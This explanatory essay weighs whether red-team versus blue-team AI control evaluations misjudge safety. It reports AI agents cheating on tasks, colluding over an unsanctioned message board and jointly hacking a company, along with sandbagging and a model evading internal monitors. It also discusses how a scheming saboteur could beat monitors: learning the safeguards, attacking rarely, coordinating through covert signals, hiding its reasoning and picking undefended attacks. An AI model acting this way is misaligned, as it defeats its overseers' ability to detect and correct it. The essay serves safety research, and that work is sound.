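# Do Red-Team Versus Blue-Team Control Evaluations Overstate or Understate AI Safety?

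## What a control evaluation measures

A control evaluation tests whether safeguards prevent harm from an AI model that is deliberately trying to cause it. A red team prepares a model to act as a saboteur, and a blue team designs the safeguards that should stop it. Researchers run the saboteur against the safeguards in an environment where it can't do real damage, count the attacks that the safeguards stop, and report the result as a safety score. Accurate scores can guide improvements to the safeguards and inform estimates of risk, as Olmo, Zhang and Tracy note in *Simulated Control Evaluations* (2026). Researchers disagree about how accurate the scores are and whether they overstate or understate safety.

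The saboteur stands in for a scheming model, one that covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend while appearing to cooperate. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as scheming only if its goals differ from the intended ones, it conceals them, and it plans towards them over several steps. A chatbot that openly threatens its users may be misaligned, but it is not scheming, because it hides nothing. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo Research says it showed in 2024 that frontier models, the most capable of their day, could scheme in controlled settings.

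A model's ability to scheme in a laboratory is weak evidence that it schemes in deployment, and developers have no reliable way to find out whether it does. A scheming model that recognised a test of its intentions would behave well during it. Human reviewers cannot read everything the model does because it takes far too many actions, and a short run of them might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Balesni and colleagues judged in 2024 that the science of alignment was too immature to be the main basis for a safety argument. The concern has since become more concrete. Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents at OpenAI had used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026 to help each other cheat on their tasks, though they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

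Control evaluations get round the question of intentions by assuming the worst about them. Redwood Research's *AI Control*, a summary by the nonprofit that introduced the approach, defines a controlled AI as one that cannot cause damage even if it is badly misaligned. The tester therefore measures what a model can do against the safeguards and leaves aside what it is inclined to do. The place of this measurement in a wider estimate of risk is clearest in a decomposition that Balesni and colleagues use:

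P(harm from scheming) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it schemes, if it can) × P(it causes harm, if it schemes)

A control evaluation provides evidence about only the last factor in the formula. The paper offers the formula as a way to organise the reasoning, and warns that any numbers put into it today would very likely be badly calibrated.

### The steps of an evaluation

*Next Steps for Control Safety Cases* (Soto, 2025) sets out the sequence of a control evaluation as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) understands it. The blue team first chooses its safeguards and writes them down. The main safeguard is usually a monitor, a model that reads another model's actions and scores how suspicious they are. Human reviewers then look closely at whatever the monitor flags. They can do this for only a small share of the work, called the audit budget. Blue teams also sort their models into trusted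 ones, which they judge too weak to scheme competently, and untrusted ones, for which they cannot rule out scheming. In a common arrangement, a trusted model monitors a stronger, untrusted one.

The red team, which knows the safeguards, then builds the attack policy, a model prompted, fine-tuned or otherwise prepared to act as the schemer. According to Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, the red team may study the kinds of task that will come up, practise against the trusted monitor and calculate how often to attack, but it may not see the specific tasks used in the test. The humans can therefore supply the strategy, but the model must produce each attack by itself in a situation it has not met before, and the test measures how well it does this. Redwood Research gives the red team these advantages to obtain a conservative estimate, one that errs towards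 overstating the danger.

The red and blue teams compete in a testbed, an environment built so that attacks can run without real harm. UK AISI describes the standard design as a set of main tasks, which are legitimate work, and side tasks, which are harmful things a malicious model might try to do along the way. The attack policy receives one of each and tries to complete the side task without drawing attention. Researchers also collect honest runs, in which the model has only the main task, to measure how often the monitor raises false alarms.

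Since the harm must not be real, each side task ends in a proxy bad outcome, a harmless event that stands for a real harm. For example, sending a large dummy file to another machine on the local network can represent the theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy of it. A program must also be able to check for the proxy, because the evaluator must know that an attack worked even when the safeguards missed it. In an early version of one testbed, a program checked whether a firewall was down by going through a list of specific ways to disable it. Redwood Research's *BashArena and Control Setting Design* explains that this made the blue team's job unrealistically easy, because a monitor could watch for the items on the list. The designers concluded that a check should look at effects, such as whether traffic gets through, regardless of how the attacker caused them.

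Balesni and colleagues propose a process in which a judge decides three things before each test: whether the red team's proposed failure is serious enough to defeat the case for deployment, whether the test is a good way to check for it, and whether the attack is legitimate. If the safeguards hold, the red team moves on to its next idea. If they fail, the blue team revises them and a new round begins. The process ends when the red team has no further proposal that the judge will accept. When there are several attack strategies, it is sensible to use the lowest safety score as the estimate, because a competent schemer would pick the strategy that works best.

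UK AISI calls its version of this impartial arbiter a green team. Soto gives examples of questions it would have to settle in consultation with outside experts. One is which models the red team may replace with saboteurs, since some are so small that nobody suspects them of competent scheming. Another is whether the red team may train a skill into a model when the developer's own tests show convincingly that the model lacks it. Doing so would make the attacker stronger than the model the developer means to deploy. Neither question has an agreed answer, and a ruling on either, made before any attack is run, could change the score.

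### The testbeds

Three testbeds recur in the argument over these scores. One is a coding-backdoor setting from 2023. According to Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*, GPT-4 stood in for a potentially deceptive model, and the safeguards had to detect backdoors in the code it wrote. Backdoors are concealed flaws that would let an attacker in later. Another testbed is Redwood Research's BashArena, from 2025, which covers computer system administration. It has 637 main tasks, which take about 50 rounds of commands on average, and four side tasks: running malware, leaking secrets, giving a user unauthorised privileges and turning off a firewall.

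LinuxArena followed in 2026. It has ten environments, each a working software system with its own code and services, and Olmo and colleagues count 92 side tasks across them. According to LinuxArena's documentation, the environments include an internal pipeline for processing recordings and a simulated clinical trial of a tuberculosis vaccine. Olmo and colleagues report that AI developers typically test the monitors around their own agents in purpose-built settings such as BashArena or LinuxArena.

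### From outcomes to a score

The safety score is the share of attacks that the safeguards stop, under a stated counting rule. The rule matters because an attack can end in more than two ways. Suppose a red team runs 100 attacks. The safeguards catch 60, five succeed unnoticed, and the other 35 fail without the monitor flagging them.

One rule counts every attack as safe unless it succeeded unnoticed, which gives 95%. Redwood Research describes a measure of this kind for the coding-backdoor study, which estimated risk as the proportion of attacks that got past all the safeguards. The other rule leaves out the 35 attacks that were neither caught nor successful and divides the 60 caught by the remaining 65, which gives 92.3%. Olmo and colleagues use this second rule, defining safety as the probability of detecting an attack before an undetected success. They count an attack as detected even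 if its side task would have failed.

The second rule includes division because it allows for repeated tries. Suppose that on each try a saboteur has a 0.60 probability of being caught and a 0.35 probability that nothing happens, in which case it tries again. The probability that the safeguards catch it before it gets through is 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.60 + 0.35² × 0.60 and so on, which sums to 0.60/(1 − 0.35), or 0.923. The first rule gives the probability for a single attack, and the second for an attacker that can fail quietly and try again. For a model that performs many tasks, the second seems the better description, provided that a quiet failure leaves the attacker no worse off.

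The rules differ by less than three points in this example, but two other made-up cases show that they can differ by far more when the attacker is clumsy.

| Caught | Successful and uncaught | Neither | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 35 | 95% | 92.3% |
| 10 | 5 | 85 | 95% | 66.7% |
| 0 | 5 | 95 | 95% | 0% |

In the bottom row, the safeguards catch nothing, but the first rule still gives a score of 95% because the attacker is incompetent. Such attackers are common in practice. When Olmo and colleagues ran attacks in LinuxArena, only 25.5% completed the side task. The two rules give the same score only when no attack falls into the "neither" column or when no attack succeeds uncaught.

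An evaluation's score also depends on the audit budget. The monitor gives each run a suspicion score, from 0 to 10 in Olmo and colleagues' experiments, and the evaluator uses the honest runs to set a threshold. At a budget of 5%, the threshold is set so that 5% of honest runs would score above it, and any attack that scores above it counts as caught. Raising the budget lowers the threshold, which raises the evaluation's score. This method assumes that reviewers will recognise any flagged attack, which is reasonable in BashArena because its side tasks practically never happen by accident.

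Evaluators also need to state whether the audit budget counts runs or individual steps. In BashArena, Redwood Research measured 74% safety with a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, as the monitor, when it flagged 4% of honest runs at least once. Because the runs are so long, the monitor reached that 4% by flagging only 0.08% of steps, so the same setting could be reported as a budget of 4% or 0.08%. Redwood Research considered auditing 4% of runs unrealistic in deployment, and thought 1% or even 0.1% more plausible.

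### Overstating and understating

A score overstates safety when it is higher than the safety of a real deployment with a scheming model, counted by the same rule and at the same audit budget, and understates it when it is lower. The earlier score of 92.3% would overstate safety by 12.3 percentage points if a scheming model deployed in the company would be caught before an undetected success only 80% of the time. It would understate safety by 5.7 points if the model would be caught 98% of the time.

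Both figures in the comparison are conditional on the model scheming. A model with no hidden goals may never attempt sabotage, and the overall risk from it may be tiny, but that affects the second factor in the formula above and does not make the 92.3% too low. To measure the true figure directly, a developer would have to let a saboteur loose on live systems and risk the harm the safeguards are meant to prevent. Researchers therefore have to estimate it indirectly, for instance by treating one testbed as if it were the deployment and trying to predict its results from another.

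The attacker, the environment, the number of trials, and the safeguards actually in use can each make the score differ from the true figure. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so a score could be close to the true figure even if two of the four were badly off.

A control evaluation measures how well the attack policy performs, and a real scheming model might do better or worse. Evaluators want red-team competitiveness, which means that the attack policy does at least as well as a real schemer would. This requires good elicitation, meaning prompting, training or tooling that brings out a model's best performance. It also requires some defence against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability in a test. Balesni and colleagues knew of no reliable way to show that a red team is more capable than the model it imitates. A red team that falls short inflates the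 safety score, and one with advantages that no schemer would have lowers it.

The environment matters because both the opportunities for harm and the traces that an attack leaves depend on particular codebases, services and tasks. Transfer error is the difference between the score predicted from one environment and the score measured in another. It is unlikely to always be small, given the purpose of the testbeds. Redwood Research wrote that such settings could be expected to teach only qualitative lessons about future deployments, such as which strategies look promising. BashArena was also aimed at the middle of the range, where better safeguards could make a difference, and left out deployments that were trivially safe or beyond control, so it is not a representative sample of the work that a company gives its models.

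With 100 attacks, chance can move the score in either direction. If two of the 35 attacks that came to nothing had slipped through instead, the second rule would have given 60/67, or 89.6%. If two of the attacks that slipped through had come to nothing, it would have given 60/63, or 95.2%.

Finally, the safeguards in the test may not be the ones the company uses. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), a proposal for independent checks on AI monitoring, lists separately the claims that monitors would detect an agent that went rogue inside the company and that monitors cover every internal use of the models. A control evaluation can support the first claim but doesn't test the second. If a monitor scores 92.3% in the test and the company then connects it to half of its agents, the score applies only to that half.

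## The case that control evaluations understate safety

The argument that control evaluations understate safety comes largely from the people who designed the method. Buck Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research deliberately give the red team more knowledge, planning ability and practice than many scheming models would have, which lowers the safety score.

In the earlier example, the safeguards caught 60 of 65 attacks, for a score of 92.3%. Suppose that three of the five successful attacks depended on knowing exactly how the monitor worked, and that the safeguards would have caught a less informed model all three times. The score against that model would be 63/65, or 96.9%, so the test would understate safety by 4.6 percentage points.

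### The attacker's advantages

*Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* (Shlegeris, 2025) lists seven assumptions, which fall into five groups: the attacker always tries to subvert the safeguards, knows what they are, knows what kinds of tasks it will face, plans well without visible reasoning, and coordinates with its copies.

Of these, constant effort looks least like the behaviour of current models. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, which is bad behaviour but falls short of a campaign of sabotage. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls this misalignment still somewhat incoherent, though it increasingly resembles a drive to score well in training and tests. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split the errors of frontier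 reasoning models into systematic and incoherent parts, and found that the incoherent part increasingly dominated as tasks got harder and reasoning got longer.

The score is conditional on scheming, so this evidence supports the case less directly than it seems to. The score is too low only if a scheming model schemes erratically, for example by abandoning an attack halfway or reporting a copy of itself that it was supposed to protect. Hägele and colleagues studied errors in general, and a schemer's sabotage might be more consistent than its mistakes. Shlegeris also suggests that training models not to scheme may mostly remove the incompetent schemers, so those that remain would tend to be competent.

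The red team's second advantage is that it knows the safeguards. A deployed model might not know which monitor reads its actions, what threshold triggers a review or how many alarms the reviewers can handle. But it could find out a good deal. Shlegeris points out that news reports and published papers may end up in its training data, and that a company may teach the model about its own software infrastructure to make it more useful. Some safeguards are also hard to hide. For example, the model will probably notice if a safeguard sometimes replaces its actions with another model's. A capable model might guess much of the rest by working out which safeguards a sensible company would choose.

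An attacker also benefits from knowing which tasks will come up, especially if it intends to attack rarely. A model that plans to attack once in 10,000 tasks has to judge whether its current task offers a better opportunity than the other 9,999, most of which it hasn't seen. A real model may have little information about what else the company uses it for.

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, in a chain of thought that a monitor can read. The conservative assumption is that the saboteur can work out an excellent strategy without writing any of it down, perhaps in a single forward pass, which is one run through the network and produces one small piece of text. It can also attack at precisely the rate it chooses, even if that is 0.01% of tasks. *Adaptive Deployment of Untrusted LLMs Reduces Distributed Threats* needed a complicated numerical optimisation, run on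 graphics processors, to find the attacker's best rate of attack. Shlegeris admits it is "basically absurd" to suppose that a model could do the same without writing anything down, but the paper assumes it can because any other guess about the attacker's strategy would have been less principled.

Finally, control evaluations assume that copies of the model act together. Copies that cannot talk to each other would need a Schelling point, a choice that each expects the others to make without having agreed on it. One example is a signal that other copies recognise and humans overlook. Shlegeris is unsure whether models about as smart as top human experts could coordinate this way. Picking such signals doesn't seem especially hard, but there is no obvious reason why ordinary training would teach it.

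Recent events make coordination in general look more realistic. According to Redwood Research, the OpenAI agents with the unsanctioned message board used it to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. But they coordinated in writing, which is easier than the silent agreement the evaluations assume. A deployment that gives copies no private channel might still defeat agents like these. However, Shlegeris notes that copies might need to pass each other only a very short message, such as a password, which could be hard to catch.

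### The research department and the forward pass

These advantages lead to an argument called "research department versus forward pass". The red team is the research department, with a full description of the safeguards and a long time to compare plans. When an attack fails, the team can find out why and train the model to do better. A scheming model in deployment has to plan in whatever thinking it can hide, with partial information and no rehearsal, since a failed attempt on a live system might expose it. Even a model as clever as the red team's members would therefore probably make worse plans.

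A control evaluation is conservative only if the model can't do extensive attack research of its own. A large company might run thousands of copies, and if they could secretly spend even 0.1% of their effort planning an attack, they might outplan any red team. Developers would need to ensure that the results of long reasoning end up in written documents, that models carry little else from one project to the next, and that someone checks the documents for plans and coded messages. If models instead shared a large long-term memory that humans couldn't read, no red team could be confident of matching the plans they might have developed there, and the evaluation would no longer be conservative.

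The argument therefore depends on how much a model can work out without writing anything down. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) tested this on 14 models and 43 benchmarks, using prompts and output restrictions to stop the models from reasoning in writing before they answered. They estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model succeeds at it half the time. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every year since 2019. They thought three minutes might be enough to decide whether to obey an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not enough for complex long-term reasoning, such as deciding to collude with other copies.

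The earlier data no longer describes the best models, so it is no longer good support for the research-department argument. The median forecast from that data was a horizon of about seven minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) applied 37 of the benchmarks to a newer OpenAI model in September 2026 and estimated its horizon at between eight minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. UK AISI had already estimated 30 minutes using only mathematics problems.

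The estimate for Astra is rough. The model scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so the suite had too few hard tasks to locate its limit. A curve fitted to the short-answer results gave a horizon of 150 minutes. The estimate fell to about 19 minutes only when the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks of tasks that would take a human between two and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. A reader of the post objected that Astra might well complete some two-hour tasks, and preferred to say only that its horizon was probably above eight minutes. However, the median horizon was only two or three minutes on the 16 benchmarks that gave usable individual results, which is some evidence for a lower estimate.

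Shlegeris writes that a very intelligent person who knows mathematics and game theory can often find a near-optimal strategy against the likely safeguards in less than an hour. GPT-5.5 was far short of that, but Astra may be close to it if its skill at puzzles and mathematics carries over to planning sabotage. Two of the benchmarks cover strategic reasoning about scheming. Without visible reasoning, Astra scored 85% on the open-ended one and 92% on the numerical one, compared with 36% and 68% for GPT-5.5, which suggests that some of the skill does carry over. The red team's advantage in thinking time has therefore probably shrunk a lot. Its advantages in information and practice don't depend on the time horizon, so the argument may now rest mostly on them.

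Much also depends on whether a model can link many short periods of hidden thought into a long one. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* develops a measure that would help to answer this. It is roughly the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something humans can read, such as a written chain of thought. A design with opaque recurrence, in which a model feeds its internal states back into itself without turning them into words, could make that chain much longer. Forkast reported in 2026 that Shlegeris warned that scaling up such designs could totally destroy developers' ability to monitor models through their written reasoning.

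OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra gives mixed evidence on this condition. OpenAI had seen no sign that the model hides coded reasoning inside ordinary text, and inferred that the risk of evasion may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. But Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, and less likely to include anything incriminating. It could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. That finding came largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitors. It is therefore evidence of what Astra can do if it tries, which is what a control evaluation is meant to test, but not of how often it tries.

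### Execution, and the trouble with training

Redwood Research makes generous assumptions about the model's strategy, but it deliberately measures how well the model carries out that strategy instead of assuming perfect execution. This is the one exception to its conservatism.

In the coding-backdoor study, the attack policy sometimes wrote backdoors that got past every safeguard. Redwood Research counted how often this happened, since a model that can identify a subtle backdoor as the best plan may still write a clumsy one most of the time. A fully conservative tester would have concluded that safety was zero because the model could produce a catastrophic action.

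Shlegeris defends the exception on practical grounds, arguing that planning has to be non-conservative somewhere, or the only safe choice is not to build or deploy any very capable model that might be dangerously misaligned. Many people who worry about AI prefer that choice, but Shlegeris considers it much less politically achievable. The exception limits the method to models that are not strongly superintelligent, since a model that could reliably find the best possible action would leave little to measure. It also means that a score is not a guaranteed minimum, because the red team's plan is probably better than the model's own, but the execution is only as good as the red team managed to elicit.

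The red team usually has to train a model to bring out its best execution, because a scheming model might sandbag. But Soto thinks that if fine-tuning added a skill the developer's tests had ruled out, the red team would be too strong and the test too conservative.

Shlegeris describes a partial remedy, which is to train the model on a large and varied set of tasks and test it on separate ones. A model that has only memorised a few patterns will then do badly. This should work for a skill such as writing subtly flawed code, because the task has many variations. It works poorly for skills with few variations. Almost any network can be trained to misbehave on 0.01% of tasks, so its success afterwards is weak evidence that it could have done so before. Beating a set of safeguards might likewise take only a few insights, and once the red team has taught them to the model, there may be nothing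 left to test it on.

Evaluations can also make an attacker unrealistically strong in ways other than training. In the talk *AI Control Needs Redteaming*, the speaker says that earlier work had given red teams "in some sense unrealistic affordances", and describes a newer design in which the model has to generate all of its own actions. Shlegeris similarly warns that if a red team taught its attack policy the results of automated searches for inputs that fool models, the policy might become much more capable than a real schemer.

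Stricter rules could reduce these errors. A neutral party might train the model to follow attack instructions in general, leaving the red team to choose only the instructions, so that the model gets less practice at the particular attack. But the tester would then have to check that the model wasn't following the practice instructions faithfully and sandbagging on the real ones, which brings back the original difficulty. It isn't clear that any training can make a model try its hardest without also making it better at the task. These points concern only what the rules allow, and whether red teams in practice match a competent schemer is a separate empirical question.

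### Why the red team keeps its advantages

Researchers know these assumptions are generous but continue to make them, partly for a reason that comes from computer security. Kerckhoffs's principle, which the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs stated in the nineteenth century, holds that a cryptographic system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The mathematician Claude Shannon put it more briefly: "the enemy knows the system". By analogy, a company shouldn't rely on safeguards that work only if the model doesn't know about them, because the company may have no way to tell when the model has found out.

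Shlegeris concedes that the analogy isn't perfect. American designers of secure devices once assumed that the first unit off the production line would go to the Kremlin. An AI company may have much more control over what its models learn, since it chooses their training data and decides what they can read during deployment. Kerckhoffs's principle also lets the defender keep one secret, the key. The nearest equivalent in a control evaluation is whatever the blue team randomizes, such as which tasks it audits. A bigger problem with the analogy is that the principle covers only what the enemy knows. It doesn't justify assuming that a model always attacks, plans brilliantly in secret or coordinates perfectly with its copies.

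Shlegeris relies on a different argument for those assumptions. Each of them might be true, and safeguards that are good enough against the stronger attacker will also be enough against a weaker one. This makes high scores more informative than low ones. If the safeguards stop 99% of attacks by a saboteur with every advantage, it matters little that a real schemer would know less. If they stop only 60%, the developer can't tell whether the safeguards are poor or the red team had too much help. The argument applies to the kinds of attack the red team tried, and critics object that no set of assumptions covers attacks nobody has thought of.

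The assumptions also make the test simpler. A developer that was free to argue that its model is bad at coordinating, or unaware of the monitor, would need evidence about abilities that are very hard to test. It might deliberately build a misleading argument, or run several weak experiments and rely on the one that looked safe. A fixed set of harsh assumptions rules out such arguments, and a regulator could write it into a standard. But someone still has to decide which models count as trusted, and Shlegeris doubts that the idea of a trusted model will be robust enough to use when control becomes important.

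### The cost of too much caution

Scores that are too low err on the side of safety, but they can still distort developers' choices between safeguards, because the conservative assumptions lower scores most for safeguards that exploit weaknesses a real model might have.

Untrusted monitoring is the clearest example. One untrusted model checks the work of another, which may be a copy of itself. Shlegeris calls this an easy technique that probably works very well if the models can't secretly collude, or sometimes if they aren't inclined to. Suppose, for illustration, that such a monitor catches 90% of attacks when it doesn't collude and none when it does. An evaluation that assumes perfect collusion scores it at 0%. A developer who puts the chance of collusion at 30% should expect it to catch 63% of attacks, and would lose a good safeguard by rejecting it because of that score.

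Conservative evaluations also undervalue two other techniques. One is probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of an attack. Shlegeris thinks these need a specialised method of evaluation. The other is searching before deployment for situations in which the model misbehaves. A conservative evaluation gives this search little credit because it assumes a schemer that always knows what is going on and so would behave well during the search, but a careless schemer might give itself away. Shlegeris suggests that when dangerous models are involved, researchers should spend most of their time on the conservative assumptions and then use their judgement to give such techniques extra weight. This is sensible, but it brings back some of the discretion that the assumptions were meant to remove.

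Excess caution also takes up people's time. According to Soto, serial time and research hours seem to be AI developers' scarcest resources, and UK AISI is trying to design a process that fits within those limits without being less robust. A developer that prepares for an impossibly strong attacker may spend months on safeguards it doesn't need, or give up on the evaluation. Soto therefore treats the choice of what to allow the red team as a balance between robustness and the resources required.

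Conservative assumptions can also focus attention on the wrong models. Shlegeris thinks it plausible that the earliest catastrophic risk will come from models that are not competent and coherent enough to fit all the assumptions. Models that fit them might come next, followed by models far too powerful for the method. Developers who design safeguards only for the middle stage could miss easy ways to catch the clumsier models that come first.

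In January 2025 Shlegeris thought that about half of control research should make the conservative assumptions, and was less enthusiastic about them than a year earlier. Much of their value lay in helping a company give outsiders clear evidence that its models posed no catastrophic risk, and Shlegeris no longer expected AI companies to produce such evidence. That was the main reason for the change, rather than the assumptions having proved false. Shlegeris thought it more likely than not that, if AI surpassed human abilities within five years, no leading company could show that its plans kept catastrophic risk below 1% a year.

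## The case that control evaluations overstate safety

Some of the best arguments for distrusting a high score come from people who helped develop the method. In *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case*, Joshua Clymer (2025) recalls once thinking of a control evaluation as a "magical box" into which a developer could put a red team, some safeguards and some computing power, and get out a reliable bound on risk. Clymer gave up this view after working with Shlegeris and UK AISI on a long paper that sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy in a given context.

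In the talk *AI Control Safety Cases*, Tomek Korbak of UK AISI gives the example of a company that uses an AI agent for software engineering and wants to claim that the probability of the agent leaking secrets is at most 1%. To treat the red team's success rate in the evaluation as an upper bound on the real risk, the company must also argue three things that the evaluation can't establish by itself: that it will deploy the safeguards it tested, that the red team was as effective as a real schemer would be, and that it can extrapolate conservatively from a small trial to a full deployment.

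Clymer found that every step of a control evaluation requires judgment. Evaluators must decide how far the red team may modify the model, whether a proxy bad outcome resembles a real attack, and how to turn the results into an estimate of risk. An evaluation can also expose an attack only if its tasks offer an opportunity for it, so whoever picks the tasks must already have thought of the attack. Clymer doubts that experiments could settle all these questions.

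However, the use of judgment alone is no reason to expect scores to be too high. *Why it's hard to make settings for high-stakes control research* gives the example of a test that counts any inserted security vulnerability as a successful attack, which gives the red team an incentive to look for the weakest vulnerability that could count. Such attacks may be hard to catch and do little harm, which would make the score too low. A stricter definition might leave out real harms and make the score too high. Clymer's own reaction to many of the possible failures was to doubt that they would really be a problem.

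A risk estimate can also be useful without being a guarantee. Greenblatt and colleagues wrote that developers would need a fair amount of judgment to use control evaluations, but thought well-run evaluations could probably support plans that cut the risk of an AI takeover to something like 10% if the models were scheming. Reliance on judgment is therefore not enough to show that control evaluations overstate safety, because the errors would also have to mainly make the risk look lower than it is.

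### Attacks that nobody thought of

Missed attacks can make an evaluation overstate safety. The estimate is the lowest score among the strategies tried, so adding another strategy can lower it or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. If the safeguards catch 95% of attacks of every kind the red team tried, but only 20% of a kind it overlooked, the evaluation gives a score of 95%, while a model that found the overlooked kind would get past the safeguards 80% of the time.

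In *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike (2025) asks how anyone could know that a red team had done enough. The team may have missed strategies or failed to bring out the model's full ability, especially on tasks that are hard to grade, such as sabotaging research. Leike adds that the test and the safeguards might have the same gaps. A monitor trained on human labels might not use its full ability to catch misbehaviour that humans would have missed, and a human red team might not think of that misbehaviour either. Leike still favours deploying monitors, because they are cheap and probably add some safety, but sees no good way to tell how much.

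The advantages that Redwood Research gives its red teams only partly address this concern, because they make an attacker better at attacks people have already thought of.

One critic objected to Greenblatt that the testers have lost if the AI can get past them with even one thing they haven't looked for. Greenblatt replied that the red team doesn't have to find every attack. It needs a representative sample of attacks as good as those the model would find. Suppose there are 20 equally promising kinds of attack, the red team finds 19, and the safeguards hold against all 19. If the safeguards work for general reasons, they will very likely hold against the twentieth too.

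Even if they don't, the model still has to choose the right attack. If it can't tell which of the 20 kinds of attack is undefended and picks one at random, the safeguards catch it 95% of the time. Trying several kinds would make it more likely to be caught.

The reply works when the attacks are of similar quality, or when the model can't tell them apart. With the safeguards that catch 95% of attacks of 19 kinds but only 20% of the twentieth kind, a model choosing at random would be caught about 91% of the time, which is close to the score, but a model that could recognise the weak spot would be caught only 20% of the time. This part of the reply also fits poorly with the conservative assumptions, under which the saboteur knows what the safeguards are. An attacker that knows them well may also know what they don't cover, so an evaluator who assumes a well-informed attacker when setting up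 the test can't then excuse the test's gaps by assuming an ignorant one.

Greenblatt accepted that the reply would fail if the model had abilities of a kind that humans wouldn't think of. Greenblatt put the chance of this at 10–20% for the first AIs useful enough to transform the economy or research, and expected good warning signs. Greenblatt made this guess when GPT-4 was among the strongest models. Greenblatt and colleagues also proposed testing for the problem by giving the red team experts with a very unusual approach to, say, hacking, and denying the blue team access to them. Safeguards that held up would have shown some robustness to an attacker whose skills differed from the defenders', but might still fail against one whose skills were stranger.

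Korbak's standard, which is close to Greenblatt's, is that the red team should find either all the strategies or ones as effective as the best. The second option is much easier to meet than the first but not much easier to verify, because the red team needs some idea of the best attack available to the model to know that another attack is as good.

### Harm over long periods

Clymer also worries that evaluation tasks might be useless because models will carry out strategies over periods too long to simulate. Testbed tasks are short compared with a real deployment, in which a company may run its agents for months. *RSI Control (2026)* studies a harm that could last even longer. A model that helps build its successor could plant a property in the successor's weights, and the generation after that could inherit it. According to the paper, earlier testbeds dealt with sabotage of code, data or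 a single research result.

Greenblatt and colleagues suggest testing some long attacks one step at a time, starting each test as if the earlier steps had already succeeded. If an attacker has a 30% chance of getting through each of three steps undetected, its chance of completing the attack is 0.3³, or 2.7%, but only if the steps are independent. A monitor that misses the first step might miss the others for the same reason, and in the worst case the attacker's chance would stay at 30%. The method also covers only attacks whose steps somebody has written down.

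Other harms involve no such steps, because they come from a model doing slightly worse work across many tasks that are hard to grade. A June 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog introduces a red-team game for this case. The blue team uses a weak, trusted model to produce scores for training a stronger, untrusted one. The red team looks for subversive behaviour that would still score well, and so might survive the training. Because the true quality of the work is unknown, a language model with extra information estimates it. This makes the problem testable, but the result depends on how accurate those estimates are.

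Testing whole projects gives a more direct answer. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had a human expert play the saboteur in 10 new research projects, each short enough to finish in under two weeks. The expert produced 10 honest records and 12 sabotaged ones. Then 25 auditors carried out 104 audits. They had 90 minutes of active work for each audit and could use AI and run experiments.

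The auditors did little better than chance. In a random pair of audits, one of a sabotaged project and one of an honest project, the sabotaged one had the higher suspicion rating 59% of the time (95% interval 37% to 77%), where guessing would give 50%. The auditors fully identified a given flaw in only 17% of cases, and 16 of the 33 flaws were not even partially identified by any auditor. At one threshold, they flagged 51% of the audits of sabotaged projects and 31% of the audits of honest ones. The small monitor in BashArena did far better, with 74% safety and many fewer false alarms.

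Differences other than the length of the projects must explain part of this gap. The saboteur was a human expert who already knew the honest result of each project, which a real schemer might not know. The harm was a misleading conclusion, which is harder to recognise than a disabled firewall. One person also produced all the sabotage, so the results may partly reflect that person's skill. But the gap is in the direction critics would predict, and a developer who had applied the BashArena score to research projects like these would have badly overestimated their safety.

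Companies can also try to stop long attacks from developing. Clymer thinks control is feasible largely because untrusted models are "time-bound", and considers it extremely important to restrict communication between them and divide up their work. Regular resets would also help. But such limits can fail, as they did at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI had intended its agents to work in isolation, but they used their message board to run projects that outlasted individual agents. A test that gives each agent a fresh start would miss attacks that build up across agents in this way.

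### Safeguards tuned to the red team

Balesni and colleagues propose a process in which the blue team keeps revising its safeguards until the red team runs out of acceptable attacks. The final score will tend to be high even if the safeguards have improved only against the attacks used to test them.

Suppose a set of safeguards initially catches 60% of attacks of every kind. The red team tries ten kinds, and the blue team makes repairs until the safeguards catch 95% of each. If every repair works against only one kind of attack, the safeguards still catch only 60% of the untested kinds, and the 95% score is 35 points too high for a model that uses one of those. If the repairs improve the monitor generally, the score may be about right. The score is 95% in both cases, so evaluators can't tell them apart by testing only those ten kinds.

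Greenblatt's reply about missed attacks depends on safeguards that work for general reasons, so it fails when the blue team has patched weaknesses one at a time. If the team has patched 19 weaknesses this way, its success against those 19 attacks is poor evidence that it would stop a twentieth.

Tuning can affect a whole field as well as a single company. *The changing north star of ai control* describes three months spent combining safeguards to get a better trade-off between safety and usefulness, and a growing worry that such results were becoming numbers researchers could optimise and publish, with only a loose connection to how fast anyone could catch a scheming model in production. If many teams tune their methods on the same few testbeds and publish the versions that do best, published scores will rise faster than safety outside those testbeds.

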